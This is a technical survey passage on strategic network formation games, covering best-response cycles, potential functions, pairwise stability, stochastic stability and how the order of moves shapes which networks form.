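Fixed budgets and free links do not guarantee convergence. In *Bounded Budget Connection (BBC) Games*, Laoutaris, Poplawski and colleagues (2008) give each player a fixed number of one-way links at no further cost, but players want short distances to everyone else instead of high centrality. If players best-respond in a suitable order, then within n² steps they form a network in which everyone can reach everyone else. Play may then continue forever, and Laoutaris and colleagues show a best-response cycle even when all players have identical budgets and preferences.

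The property that stops one player's improving move from harming another in the Katz game does not hold for distances. Suppose six players have one link each. A links to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, while E and F link to each other. D reaches only E and F, so it gains by redirecting its link to A, which lets it reach A, B and C. A could previously reach all five other players, but now it cannot reach E or F, because it reached them only through D's old link and the new one leads back to A.

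With Katz payoffs, A would value what lies beyond D in the same proportions as D does, because walks that return to A also count. Counting those walks is reasonable if repeated contact adds influence, but not if players want to reach as many different people as possible.

### Caring about relative standing

The proof also fails, for a different reason, if each player in the Katz game wants the largest possible share of total centrality. In the three-player example, player 3's share is 27% after player 2's first move and falls to 13% when player 1 moves, although player 3's centrality stays at 0.25, so payoffs no longer rise together. Catalano and colleagues face the same obstacle in the PageRank game, where centralities always sum to 1, and use a potential function instead.

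The Katz game with shares still converges. Since cⱼ = pⱼ + qⱼ(1 + cᵢ), a move that raises cᵢ always raises it by a larger percentage than anyone else's centrality. A player therefore maximises its share by maximising its centrality, as long as another player has some influence. The best responses are the same as before, so the centralities still rise to c* even though the payoffs go up and down.

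Caring only about rank weakens the results more, because a player then has no reason to raise its centrality unless it can overtake someone. With the same three budgets, if player 1 puts everything on itself, player 2 puts 0.25 on player 1, and player 3 puts 0.05 on player 1, their centralities are 1, 0.5 and 0.1. Player 2 could reach at most 0.8 and player 3 at most 0.4, so neither can move up a place, and the network is an equilibrium. Many other centralities are also possible in equilibrium, so the uniqueness result no longer holds.

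When links benefit both ends, a player's share of the total Katz centrality can fall even as its own centrality rises. In *Game Theoretic Formation of a Centrality Based Network*, Tatko and Griffin (2012) define a player's payoff as its share of the Katz centrality in its connected group, multiplied by the number of other players in the group, minus the cost of its links. Suppose five players form a star with a weight of 0.1 per link. If two outer players link to each other, the centre's Katz centrality rises from 0.458 to 0.485, because more walks now pass through its neighbours. But its share falls from 44% to 36%, so the centre is worse off under these payoffs.

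## Best-response cycles in network creation games

In the network creation game, a move that shortens one player's routes can lengthen another's, so payoffs need not rise together as they do in the Katz game. If the network is a tree, with exactly one route between any two players, a potential function still exists for players who redirect one link at a time. Play can cycle if the network has even one more link than a tree.

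Kawald and Lenzner compare four versions of the game, which differ in what a player may do in one turn.

| Game | What a player may do in one turn |
|---|---|
| Swap game | Redirect one of its links, whoever owns it |
| Asymmetric swap game | Redirect one link that it owns |
| Greedy buy game | Buy, delete or redirect one link of its own |
| Buy game | Replace all the links it owns with any other set |

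The buy game is the original network creation game. In all four games, the players at both ends of a link can use it, and distance is measured as either a player's total distance to the others (the sum version) or its greatest distance to any of them (the max version). Link prices don't matter in the two swap games because players can't buy or delete links.

### Why play ends on a tree

Suppose player *u* in a tree replaces its link to *x* with a link to *y*. Removing the old link splits the tree into *u*'s side, with *A* players, and *x*'s side. The new target *y* must be on *x*'s side, or the network would be disconnected and *u*'s cost would be infinite.

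In the sum version, let *D* be the amount by which *u*'s total distance falls. Distances within each side do not change, and every route between the two sides uses *u*'s link, so each of the *A* players on *u*'s side gains *D*. Players on the other side may gain or lose individually, but their costs also fall by *A* × *D* in total because distances are the same in both directions. The total cost of all players therefore falls by 2*AD*, so total cost is an ordinal potential, as Lenzner had shown in earlier work.

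The total distance in a tree is largest for a path, at n(n² − 1)/3, and smallest for a star, at 2(n − 1)². Each improving swap lowers the total by at least 2, so play with 100 players must end within 156,849 moves. The bound grows like n³.

The max version needs a different potential, the list of players' costs sorted from highest to lowest. If *u*'s greatest distance falls, everyone on its side gains. A player on the other side can lose only if its farthest player is now someone on *u*'s side, say *z*. The loser's new cost is then at most *z*'s new cost, which is lower than *z*'s old cost because *z* gained. The first entry that changes in the sorted list must therefore fall.

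Kawald and Lenzner bound the number of moves by counting how many can occur before the diameter *D*, the greatest distance between any two players, must fall. They pick the path of length *D* that lasts longest. Fewer than n − D players are off this path, and only they can move without shortening it. Each can lower its cost from at most *D* to about *D*/2, by at least 1 per move, and these moves raise nobody's cost. Fewer than nD/2 moves can therefore occur at each diameter, which again gives a total of order n³.

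Play ends much sooner under the max-cost policy, which lets the worst-off player move first. In a tree, the player with the highest cost always has only one link. In the max version, its best response is to link to the centre of the rest of the tree, which roughly halves its cost. Each of the n players therefore moves about log n times, and play ends within order n log n moves. Some paths do take that long. In the sum version, play ends within n − 3 moves for even n above 2, and within about 1.5n moves for odd n.

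All these bounds also hold in the asymmetric swap game, where ownership rules out some moves but does not add any.

### Three players who take turns improving

On networks that are not trees, Kawald and Lenzner found a best-response cycle of three networks in the max swap game. Nine players are enough to produce such a cycle. They form groups A, B and C, each with members 1, 2 and 3, and have these permanent links:

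- In each group, member 1 has links to members 2 and 3.
- A2, B2 and C2 all have links to one another.
- A2 has a link to B3, B2 to C3, and C2 to A3.

Two more links connect A1, B1 and C1, and these are the ones that move.

| Links among A1, B1 and C1 | Player who can improve | Three links away from | Redirects its link |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1–B1 and B1–C1 | A1 | C3 | From B1 to C1 |
| A1–C1 and B1–C1 | B1 | A3 | From C1 to A1 |
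| A1–B1 and A1–C1 | C1 | B3 | From A1 to B1 |

Each move lowers the mover's cost from 3 to 2. A1's move brings C3 closer but removes the link through which B1 reached A3. B1's move then does the same to C1, and C1's move does the same to A1, which restores the first network.

No other player can improve. A3, B3 and C3 also have a cost of 3, but each is three links away from the other two, who have no neighbour in common, so redirecting a single link cannot bring both within two links. Everyone else has a cost of 2, which only a direct link to every other player could reduce.

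No move policy can break the cycle, because only one player can improve at each step, but a player's choice among its best responses can. In the first network, A1 could instead redirect its link from A2 to B2, which also lowers its cost to 2. Nobody could then improve, so play would stop.

### A cycle that best responses cannot leave

In the sum version of the asymmetric swap game, Kawald and Lenzner found a cycle of four networks that best responses cannot leave. The networks have 24 players, of whom six, *a* to *f*, are central and 18 are followers. Each follower has a single link to a central player, who owns the link. Player *a* has four followers, *b* has none, *c* and *e* have five each, *d* has one and *f* has three.

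Player *a* owns a link to *e*, player *b* owns links to *c* and *e*, and player *d* owns links to *a*, *c* and *e*. These links stay in place. Player *f* owns one link, which it switches between linking to *d* and linking to *e*, and *b* owns a third link, which it switches between *f* and *a*.

| *f*'s link goes to | *b*'s link goes to | Best response | Mover's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* | *f* | *f* redirects to *e* | 55 → 51 |
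| *e* | *f* | *b* redirects to *a* | 48 → 47 |
| *e* | *a* | *f* redirects to *d* | 58 → 57 |
| *d* | *a* | *b* redirects to *f* | 51 → 48 |

At first *f* can reach *c* and its followers through *b*, so it prefers a link to *e*, which has more followers than *d*. Player *b* can then reach *f* through *e*, so it gains by replacing its link to *f* with one to *a*. This leaves *f* three links away from *c*, so *f* returns to *d*, which has a link to *c*. Now *b* is three links away from *f* and restores its link to *f*.

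The four moves form one of the four-move loops used to test for an exact potential. Each move lowers the mover's cost, by 4, 1, 1 and 3 respectively, so the game cannot have a potential of any kind.

At each step of the cycle, only one player can improve, and that player has only one best response, so the game is not weakly acyclic under best responses. This remains true if players may redirect several links at once.

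A player could take the game out of these four networks by making an improving move that is not the best one. In the first network, *f* could link to *a* and save 3 instead of 4. If the host graph (the graph of permitted links) excludes the link between *a* and *f*, the player whose turn it is has only one improving move at every step. The game is then not weakly acyclic even when players may make any improving move.

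Kawald and Lenzner give a cycle of six networks for the max version of the asymmetric swap game. In two of these networks, two players can improve, but each has a best response that continues the cycle, so again no move policy can guarantee convergence.

### One link more than a tree

The proof for trees relies on every link being the only connection between two parts of the network. This is not true of links on a ring, since removing any one of them disconnects no one. Players near the player who moves then no longer gain equally from the move, and the value of a link on the ring depends on where the other links lead.

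A network with *n* players and *n* links has exactly one ring if it is connected. Kawald and Lenzner show that this is enough for a cycle in the sum version of the asymmetric swap game, even when every player owns one link. Their players belong to groups *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, but only a₁ and b₁ move:

1. Player a₁ redirects its link from b₁ to c₁. Group *c* has one more member than groups *b* and *d* together, so a₁ saves 1.
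2. Player b₁ redirects its link from d₁ to a₄ and saves 2.
3. Player a₁ returns to b₁. It would have lost 1 by doing so before, but b₁'s new link now also brings a₄ and a₅ one step closer, so it saves 1.
4. Player b₁ returns to d₁. This brings it 8 steps closer to group *d* in total and costs it 7 steps elsewhere, so it saves 1.

Ehsani and colleagues had asked how quickly play converges when every player has a fixed budget of links. These four moves form a cycle, so play may not converge at all. A similar cycle exists in the max version, and Kawald and Lenzner also found cycles in both versions when every player owns two links.

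### Buying and deleting links

Earlier researchers had found cycles of improving moves in both versions of the buy game, but some of the moves were not best responses. Kawald and Lenzner found cycles that consist only of best responses. Their cycle for the sum version has seven players and works for any link price α between 7 and 8. Suppose α = 7.5 and the players start in the path g, f, e, d, c, b, a. Player g owns its link to f, and c owns its link to b.

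| Step | Best response | Mover's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | g redirects its link from f to c | 28.5 → 22.5 |
| 2 | f buys a link to b | 19 → 18.5 |
| 3 | c deletes its link to b | 16.5 → 16 |
| 4 | g redirects its link from c to f | 28.5 → 22.5 |
| 5 | c buys a link to b | 19 → 18.5 |
| 6 | f deletes its link to b | 16.5 → 16 |

Players c and f take turns paying for a link to b. When g attaches to c, f is at the end of a path and buys a link to b, which closes a ring. Player c no longer needs its link to b and deletes it, which puts g at the end of a path again. Steps 4 to 6 repeat the pattern with c and f in opposite roles. No mover could do better with any other set of links, so the cycle occurs in both the greedy buy game and the buy game. The cycle starts from a tree, so the convergence result for swaps on trees does not extend to buying and deleting.

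The cycle rules out a potential function, but the game still has equilibria. At this price, any star in which each link has exactly one buyer is an equilibrium.

These seven players can still reach an equilibrium despite the cycle. In step 1, player g could link to d at the same cost as linking to c. The players can then reach a network where nobody wants to change anything in at most three more best responses. Other players also have improving moves during the cycle, including player a in the first network. Kawald and Lenzner could not construct a buy-game cycle in which only one player can improve at each step, so a suitable move policy might guarantee convergence.

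Restricting which links players can use removes these escapes. If they can use only the links in the starting path and the links b–f and c–g, then in each network in the cycle only one player has an improving move, and that player has only one, so no sequence of improving moves reaches an equilibrium.

In the max version, two players take turns buying and then deleting links to the same third player, at any link price between 1 and 2. At a price of 1.5, the first player buys a link and lowers its cost from 5 to 4.5. The second then buys one and lowers its cost from 4 to 3.5. The second link shortens the first player's routes, so the first player deletes its own link and lowers its cost from 4.5 to 4. This raises the second player's cost to 4.5, and it deletes its link to bring the cost back to 4. Kawald and Lenzner also found cycles in games where both players must agree to a link.

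### Link prices at which players can reach equilibrium

Despite these cycles, the buy game may be weakly acyclic. *On Strong Equilibria and Improvement Dynamics in Network Creation Games* (Janus and de Keijzer, 2017) proves that the sum version is weakly acyclic for some link prices.

If α is below 1, a direct link to any player is worth its price. A player's only best response is to pay for a link to everyone who is not already paying for a link to that player. Each switch to this best response increases the number of links with exactly one payer. Best-response dynamics therefore always terminates, with a link between every two players.

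When α is exactly 1, Janus and de Keijzer construct a sequence of improving moves that ends in an equilibrium. Players first buy links to anyone three or more links away. Each such link costs 1 and reduces the buyer's total distance to other players by at least 2. Once all players are within two links of each other, they delete any link that both ends are paying for.

For higher prices, with 2 ≤ α < n/2, the proof covers starting networks that are trees. Every tree has a central player whose removal would leave no connected group with more than n/2 members. Each player two or more links away from this player buys a direct link to it. This shortens the buyer's distance to at least n/2 others, which saves more than α. Once everyone has a link to the central player, the others delete their links to one another. Each deletion saves α and adds only 1 to the owner's distances. For example, a path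 of ten players with α = 4 becomes a star after seven purchases and seven deletions. Each move lowers the cost of the player who makes it, but it need not be a best response.

The finite improvement property fails for many of the same values of α. Janus and de Keijzer conclude from earlier work that it fails for α above 2 and for α between 1 and 1.5, although it holds with three players whenever α is above 1.

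Neither paper settles whether the buy game is weakly acyclic at every price. Kawald and Lenzner think it possible that the max-cost policy, or a random choice of mover, always leads to equilibrium. They also think some starting networks might have no improving path to an equilibrium, and they consider either claim hard to prove. Janus and de Keijzer leave open the case where α is above n/2, and the case where α is between 1 and n/2 and the starting network is not a tree. They state the question for a version of the game in which groups of players may also change their links together.

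### Fixed numbers of one-way links

Laoutaris, Rajaraman and colleagues, in *A bounded-degree network formation game*, study a game in which each player has *k* one-way links and wants short distances to everyone else. A best response never reduces the number of players that the mover can reach. Anyone who can reach the mover can then reach at least as many players as the mover can, and everyone else's number stays the same. In a list of these numbers from lowest to highest, the first entry that changes must therefore rise. But once everyone can reach everyone, the list stays constant and no longer limits play.

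Play can then cycle. In one example, seven players, numbered 0 to 6, have two links each and take turns in a fixed order. Players 6, 3, 2, 6, 3 and 2 change their links in that order, while the others have nothing to gain from a change when their turns come. These six changes return the network to its original state.

This game nevertheless has an equilibrium for any number of players and any *k* if all players value one another equally. Laoutaris and colleagues construct one from a tree in which each player links to *k* others and the players at the bottom link back towards the top. The total distance in this equilibrium is at most about twice the lowest possible.

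If players care more about reaching some players than others, a game with eleven or more players may have no equilibrium. In one example, two central players each want to reach the other through intermediaries, and each chooses between two possible links. After the intermediaries adjust to these choices, exactly one of the two can reach the other. The player without a route gains by switching its link. The intermediaries then adjust again, which cuts off the other player's route. Deciding whether a given game of this kind has an equilibrium is NP-hard.

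The max-cost policy is less reliable here than on trees. For the game with equal preferences, Laoutaris and colleagues found starting networks from which it does not converge, although it always converged in their experiments when play began with no links. Play in a fixed order also reached equilibrium in every simulation that started from a regular pattern or from a ring with random extra links. But the number of moves varied widely and may grow exponentially with the number of players. The researchers did not determine whether some sequence of best responses leads from every starting network to an equilibrium.

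### How often play cycles from random starts

Kawald and Lenzner found no cycles in several million simulated runs of the greedy buy game or in their simulations of the asymmetric swap game. They did not simulate the buy game, where computing a best response is NP-hard.

The simulations of the asymmetric swap game consisted of 10,000 runs per setting, each starting from a random network in which every player owned the same number of links. With one exception in the max version, every run ended within 5n moves. For the greedy buy game, there were 5,000 runs per setting, each starting from a random connected network with n, 2n or 4n links. Every run ended within 7n moves in the sum version and 8n in the max version.

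The max-cost policy was usually faster than a random choice of mover in the sum versions, but it was slower in the max version of the greedy buy game when the starting network had many links. In the sum version of that game, almost all the final networks were stars.

Moves that raise other players' costs were very common in these simulations. Kawald and Lenzner suggest that no cycles occurred because players whose costs rise can usually offset the increase on their own turn. A cycle needs an unusual sequence of moves that returns every player's cost exactly to its earlier value.

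These results suggest that cycles are rare from random starts, but the simulations only set the price α between n/10 and n, and the seven-player cycle needs α between n and n + 1. Players also always chose their best single change, so the runs give little evidence about players who accept any improvement.

### Newer variants

Play can cycle even on trees if players care about reaching only some of the other players. Kawald and Lenzner report that Cord-Landwehr and colleagues found such a best-response cycle in the max swap game. The proof that rules out cycles on trees fails here because players on the mover's side may want to reach different players, so they no longer all gain from the move.

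In a geometric variant, players are points in a space, and each compares the length of its routes with the direct distances. Laoutaris and colleagues note that Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer showed it is NP-hard to decide whether an equilibrium exists in this variant. Play may fail to settle because the game has no equilibrium.

*Network Creation Games with 2-Neighborhood Maximization* (2025) models players who want as many others as possible within two links. It gives a cycle of six improving moves by three players. They only redirect links, so the cycle works at any link price. The moves need not be best responses, so the example rules out the finite improvement property but leaves open whether players who always choose their best move can cycle. Finding that best move is NP-hard. It can require finding a smallest group of players who between them have links to everyone else, since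 linking to such a group brings everyone within two links.

*The Price of Universal Temporal Reachability* (Bui-Xuan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lets players choose when each link is active as well as where it leads. Players want to reach everyone else through few links, and a player pays α for every time slot in which it maintains a link. A message must cross links at strictly increasing times. If one link is active only at time 1 and the next only at time 2, a message can cross them in that order but not in reverse.

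Bui-Xuan and colleagues prove that, for α of at least 3, this game has a best-response cycle of six moves, in which three players repeatedly add and remove direct links to the same fourth player. The game still has an equilibrium for every α, in which every two players share a link that is active only at time 1. No message can then use two links in a row, so a player who dropped a link would lose contact with the player at the other end. Adding a link or changing a link's time could not shorten any route, because all players are already one link apart.

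## Links that need the consent of both players

In most of the games so far, a player could form a link without asking anyone. When both sides must agree, two players may lack a link that both want, because neither can create it alone. Best responses by single players cannot add such a link, so the models in this section let a pair of players move together.

### Pairwise stability

In 1991 Roger Myerson proposed a simple game with mutual consent. All players simultaneously name the partners they want, and a link forms if both players name each other. Jackson (2001) points out in *The Stability and Efficiency of Economic and Social Networks* that the game has many unappealing Nash equilibria, including one in which nobody names anyone. Suppose a link is worth 1 to each of two players and costs each of them 0.5. If player 2 names nobody, player 1 gains nothing by naming player 2, because the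 link does not form. The same holds for player 2, so naming nobody is an equilibrium in which both get 0, even though each would get 0.5 from the link. The empty network is an equilibrium whatever the payoffs are.

Jackson and Wolinsky (1996), in *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks*, introduced pairwise stability to deal with this. Write g + ij for network *g* with a link between *i* and *j* added, and g − ij for *g* with that link removed. A network *g* is pairwise stable if:

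- for every link ij in *g*, Uᵢ(g) ≥ Uᵢ(g − ij) and Uⱼ(g) ≥ Uⱼ(g − ij);
- for every link ij not in *g*, if Uᵢ(g + ij) > Uᵢ(g), then Uⱼ(g + ij) < Uⱼ(g).

Either player can cut a link, but a new link forms only if one player gains and the other does not lose. In the two-player example, the empty network fails the second condition, so only the network with the link is pairwise stable.

The definition covers only changes to one link at a time. A network can therefore be pairwise stable even if a player would gain by cutting two links together but lose by cutting either one alone, or if three players would gain only by forming all three links among themselves. For this reason, Jackson treats pairwise stability as a necessary but possibly not sufficient condition for a network to last.

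### Improving paths and closed cycles

In *The Evolution of Social and Economic Networks*, Jackson and Watts (2002) study how players might reach a pairwise stable network. They define an improving path as a sequence of networks in which each step adds or cuts one link. A player cuts a link only if that player gains by it, and two players add a link only if at least one of them gains and neither loses. A network is pairwise stable exactly when no improving path leaves it.

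From every network, some improving path leads either to a pairwise stable network or into a closed cycle. A closed cycle is a set of two or more networks in which improving paths lead from each network to all the others, but never out of the set. To see why, pick a network *g* that leads to the fewest networks among all those that improving paths can reach from the starting point. Any network *h* reachable from *g* leads only to networks that *g* also leads to. Since *h* cannot lead to fewer networks than *g*, it leads to all of them, including back to *g*. If *g* leads to no other network, it is pairwise stable. Otherwise, *g* and the networks it leads to form a closed cycle. If every improving change has some fixed positive chance of happening at each step, play ends in a pairwise stable network or a closed cycle with probability one, by the same reasoning as for weakly acyclic games.

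Jackson gives an example with no pairwise stable network. People trade two goods with everyone in their connected group, and larger groups offer better trades, though each extra member adds less. In units of 1/96, trading is worth 12 to each member of a group of two, 16 in a group of three and 18 in a group of four. Each link lowers the payoff of each of the two people it joins by 5. With four players, the following changes form a cycle.

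| Links | Payoffs of players 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Improving change |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 and 3–4 | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 2 and 3 add a link |
| 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4 | 13, 8, 8, 13 | 3 cuts its link to 4 |
| 1–2 and 2–3 | 11, 6, 11, 0 | 2 cuts its link to 3 |
| 1–2 | 7, 7, 0, 0 | 3 and 4 add a link |

No other network is stable either. Players cut any link that is not needed to hold a group together. In a group of three or more with no unnecessary links, some player has only one link, and that player's partner gains by cutting it, since this saves 5 and loses at most 4. Only pairs and single players remain, but two single players want to link, and so do members of two different pairs. Of the 64 possible networks, 33 belong to one closed cycle, and play moves among them forever. The line of four gives the players a total of 42, the most any network can give, but player 3 gains 3 by cutting the link to player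 4, who loses 13.

Jackson and Watts show that cycles cannot occur if each network has a number F(g) such that, for any two networks g and g′ that differ by one link, moving from g to g′ is an improving change exactly when F(g′) > F(g). F is an ordinal potential for changes that may be made by a pair of players. Each improving change raises F, so play must end at a pairwise stable network. If players are never indifferent between two networks that differ by one link, the absence of cycles also implies that such a function exists. Gilles (2005) relates functions of this kind to the potentials of a game in which links need consent.

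A function of this kind exists whenever the two players at the ends of a link always gain or lose equally from it, and *F* changes by that same amount. Jackson shows that the Myerson value, a rule for dividing a network's total value among its players, meets this condition. The rule gives each player the value it adds on joining, averaged over all orders in which the players could join one at a time. Under this rule there are no cycles, whatever the total value of each network. In the trading example, the two ends can gain very different amounts. In the line of four, the link between players 3 and 4 is worth 13 to player 4 and −3 to player 3.

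### What small errors select

When several networks are stable, improving paths alone do not show which one to expect. Jackson and Watts therefore add errors. At each step, two randomly chosen players do what they want about their link with probability 1 − ε and the opposite with probability ε. These errors keep the network from ever settling permanently, but as ε approaches zero, play spends almost all its time at networks that economists call stochastically stable. These networks take the fewest errors to reach from elsewhere, and each is either pairwise stable or part of a closed cycle.

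Suppose that three players each earn 3 from a project that needs all three links among them, and that each link costs each of its two players 1. Each player then gets 1 in the triangle and 0 in the empty network. Both networks are pairwise stable, because a first link costs its two players 1 each and brings them nothing, while a player who cuts a link in the triangle falls from 1 to −1. Going from the empty network to the triangle takes two errors, one for each of the first two links, after which the last pair gains by linking. Going back takes only one error, which removes a link from the triangle. If chance next picks one of the two pairs still linked, a member of that pair cuts the link, and the last link is later cut in the same way.

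With ε = 0.01, the network is empty about 96% of the time and complete about 1% of the time. Errors thus favour the worse of two stable networks, a possibility that Jackson and Watts demonstrate. In some matching problems, however, they find that errors select exactly the networks in the core, which are efficient and which no group of players could leave to its own advantage.

Counting the errors is laborious in larger games. In *A Characterization of Stochastically Stable Networks*, Tercieux and Vannetelbosch (2004) avoid the count by using a stricter form of pairwise stability with an adjustable parameter *p*. If a network meets this condition at *p* = 1/2, it is the only stochastically stable network, but such a network does not always exist.

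### Why stars seldom form

Even when players make no errors, chance can keep them from reaching the best stable network. In *A Dynamic Model of Network Formation* (Watts 2001), players start with no links and meet in random pairs. Their payoffs follow Jackson and Wolinsky's connections model, in which a player gets δᵏ from each player at distance *k*, with 0 < δ < 1, and each link costs both of its players *c*.

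*Strategic Network Formation and Network Allocation Rules* (Rusinowska, 2014) summarises the results. If *c* is above δ, the network stays empty. If *c* is below δ − δ², everyone links with everyone. In between, a star is pairwise stable and gives the highest total payoff, but with more than three players the probability that it forms is below one and falls to zero as the number of players grows.

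The reason is that a star forms only if every outer player's first link is with the eventual centre. Suppose the centre has links to all the others but one. If the remaining player already has a link, it is two steps from the centre. The centre would then gain only δ − δ² from a direct link, which is less than the link's cost *c*, so it refuses. The last player to join must therefore have had no links, and the same argument applies to those who joined earlier. But two players who are not yet connected always link when they meet, whether or not one of them is the centre.

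If players add or cut one link at a time, four players form a star with probability 4/5 × 1/3, or about 27%. After the first link, five pairs would link if they met. Four of them include one of the first two players, and a link between any of these four pairs keeps a star possible. The last player must then meet the centre before meeting either outer player, which has a chance of one in three. The probability of a star falls to about 5% with five players and about 1 in 3.4 million with ten.

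When a link costs slightly more than δ, players can fail to form a network that would benefit them all. Take four players, with δ = 0.5 and *c* = 0.55. In a line, the two end players would get about 0.33 each and the two middle players 0.15 each. But each middle player would cut the link to the end player, because it costs 0.55 and is worth only 0.5. Jackson shows that the empty network, where everyone gets 0, is the only pairwise stable one in such cases.

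### When each further link costs more

In Watts's model, players meet at random. San Román's *Order of Play in Sequential Network Formation* (2025) instead compares fixed rules for who moves next, in a model where each additional relationship is harder for a player to maintain.

Each player *i* chooses an effort xᵢ and receives

xᵢ + α Σⱼ xᵢxⱼ − xᵢ²/2,

where the sum runs over *i*'s partners and α is a small positive number. Effort therefore pays more when partners also make an effort. The best choice is xᵢ = 1 + α Σⱼ xⱼ. When everyone chooses this way, xᵢ equals the player's Bonacich centrality, which is one more than its Katz centrality when every link has weight α. Substituting it into the payoff gives xᵢ²/2, so a player gains from any link that makes it more central.

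A new link costs c(*d*) to a player who already has *d* links. The first link is free, and each further link costs more than the last. On its turn, a player considers the links that the other player would accept and proposes the one that would raise its own payoff most. Both players are myopic, so each compares only the immediate gain from the link with its own cost.

Players never cut a link, because they pay for it once, cannot recover the money, and would become less central by cutting it. With *n* players, play must therefore end after at most n(n − 1)/2 links have formed. This proof of convergence depends on those assumptions. If players paid for their links continually, some might want to cut them. San Román notes that letting players cut and add links in the same move could also produce cycles.

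San Román's two main rules differ in who moves after a link forms. The player who proposed the link moves again under the sender rule, while the player who accepted it moves next under the receiver rule. If that player has no worthwhile link to add, the turn goes to a random player who does, from outside the connected group if possible. Two further rules give priority to players inside the group and usually lead to groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else.

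### One set of costs, two networks

Four players are enough to show the difference. The table uses the numbers from one of San Román's six-player examples, where α = 0.01, a second link costs 0.01, and a third costs 5, so no player will form a third link.

| Step | Receiver rule | Sender rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 links with 2 | 1 links with 2 |
| 2 | 2 links with 3 | 1 links with 3 |
| 3 | 3 links with 1 | 4 links with 2 |
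| 4 | No further link is possible | 4 links with 3 |
| Final network | A triangle, with player 4 alone | A circle of four |

At step 2, a second link is worth about 0.01026 to the player who proposes it, slightly more than its cost. Under the receiver rule, player 3 then chooses player 1, who would bring it 0.01036, over player 4, who would bring it 0.01026. Every member of the triangle now has two links and refuses player 4. Under the sender rule, player 4 gets a turn while players 2 and 3 still have only one link each, and both accept.

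After link costs, each player in the triangle or the circle has a payoff of about 0.511, while a player left alone has 0.5. San Román finds that playing last is usually harmful for this reason: earlier players already have all the links they want, and those who remain must form a smaller group. (When players foresee one another's moves, the last mover can suffer because the others leave it to pay for links.)

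The number of players determines which rule leaves some players worse off than others. With six players and the same costs, the receiver rule gives two triangles and equal payoffs, while the sender rule gives a circle of four and a separate pair, whose members do slightly worse. In general, San Román shows that payoffs are equal if the number of players is a multiple of the size of the first group. They can also be equal when the last group is smaller. For example, the members of a triangle do as well as those of a circle of four, because all of them have two links.

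### Circles and two-sided networks

San Román shows that, under the receiver rule, players form a circle of four or more if a third link costs too much and a second link has an intermediate cost. At that cost, a member of a pair must be unwilling to link with a single player but willing to link with a member of another pair. For α = 0.01, the link with a single player is worth 0.01026 and the link with a member of another pair is worth 0.01036, so a cost of 0.0103 satisfies the condition. Players first form pairs, then the pairs join into a line, and then the two ends of the line link.

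San Román argues that the sender rule cannot produce a circle of more than five players, because a single player who joins one end of a line moves again at once and links with the other end, which closes the circle. But this assumes that the player at the end of a line accepts a link with a single player. When α = 0.01 and a second link costs 0.0103, the end player refuses, because the link is worth only about 0.01026. Single players must then pair up before they can join, and six players form a circle of six under the sender rule too. For this α, San Román's argument applies only when a second link costs between about 0.010256 and 0.010257.

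The result for complete bipartite networks is better supported. In such a network, the players are split into two sides, and each player has links to everyone on the other side and nobody on their own. Suppose there are six players, a second link costs 0.01, a third costs 0.0103 and a fourth costs 5. Under the sender rule, player 1 links with players 4, 5 and 6 and then stops. Player 2 links with the same three because they are now more central than player 3, who has no links. Player 3 then does the same. Under the receiver rule, player 2 links with player 3, who links back to player 1. This creates a triangle, which a bipartite network cannot contain.

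Under either rule, these examples lead to only one kind of network, no matter which players are randomly selected. San Román finds that a single rule can lead to several kinds only when the marginal costs of links are intermediate. If costs rise steeply early on, players stop adding links before different selections can lead to different kinds of network. If costs stay low enough, everyone links with everyone.

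In one example with intermediate costs, six players under the receiver rule form two triangles and then four links between the triangles. If player 6 moves next, it links with player 2. Players 1 and 4 then stay at three links each, because they are already linked to each other and the other players all have four links and refuse a fifth. If player 4 moves next instead, two more links form and everyone ends up with four.

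### When the order does not matter

San Román contrasts these results with the mutual favourite property, a condition that Sadler proposed in 2025. It requires that, throughout play, a player's preferred partner also prefers that player to all others. The order of moves then doesn't affect the final network, since two such players choose each other whichever of them moves first.

The four-player example shows what can go wrong without it. After player 1 has linked with players 2 and 3, those two would gain most from linking with each other. But under the sender rule, player 4 moves first and offers player 2 a link, which player 2 accepts because it is worth slightly more than it costs. Player 2 then has two links and can no longer accept player 3. The order of moves could also decide the outcome in the cost-sharing games, but there an early mover changed the price of a path rather than a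 partner's willingness to link.

*Nestedness in Networks*, by König, Tessone and Zenou, uses the same payoffs but without costs that rise with each link. At each step, a randomly chosen player either links with the partner who raises its payoff most or loses its least valuable link. König and colleagues show that whenever *j* is the best new partner for *i*, *i* is also a best new partner for *j*. The order of turns affects which players become central, but the network is always a nested split graph, in which the partners of a player with few links are also partners of those with more. A star is a simple example.

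*Network Formation with Multigraphs and Strategic Complementarities* (Joshi, Mahmud and Sarangi, 2019) has a similar result for players who inherit one network, such as family ties, and build a second, such as business ties, starting with no links. Players may cut links but never want to, and play ends at a pairwise stable network. If the inherited network is a nested split graph, the new one is empty, complete or another nested split graph. The players with the most inherited links also have the most new ones, which Joshi and colleagues call the silver spoon effect. If everyone is equally central in the inherited network, the new network is either empty or complete.

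In both models, players agree that more central partners are better, and those partners stay willing to link as they gain links. If costs rise with each added link, popular players lose that willingness, so it matters who reaches them first. If every link in the four-player example instead cost each of the two players it joins 0.01, all six links would form under either rule, because the first link is worth 0.01015 to each player and later ones are worth more.

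## Leader-follower and one-pass play solved by backward induction

Players who foresee how others will reply may buy a link that lowers their payoff at first, or refuse one that would raise it immediately. Myopic players do neither. Backward induction shows what players with foresight do by reasoning backwards from the last move.

### What a leader gains by committing

Suppose a leader commits to its links and faces one follower, who has exactly one best response r(*a*) to each choice *a*. The leader then picks the *a* that gives it the highest payoff when the follower answers with r(*a*).

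Such a leader does at least as well as in (a*, b*), its best pure Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, where "pure" means that nobody randomises. The follower's only best response to a* is b*, so r(a*) = b*. The leader can therefore get its equilibrium payoff by committing to a*, and some other commitment may give it a higher payoff.

In the two-player link game, a leader who buys the link gets 0.5. If the leader buys nothing, the follower gets 0.5 by buying the link and 0 otherwise, so the follower buys it and the leader gets 1. The leader therefore buys nothing and the follower buys the link, whereas in myopic play from the empty network the first mover buys it.

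The follower would like to threaten never to buy the link. If the leader believed this, the leader would buy it. These plans form a Nash equilibrium because neither player could gain by changing only its own plan. The equilibrium is not subgame-perfect, because if the leader did not buy, the follower would lose 0.5 by carrying out the threat.

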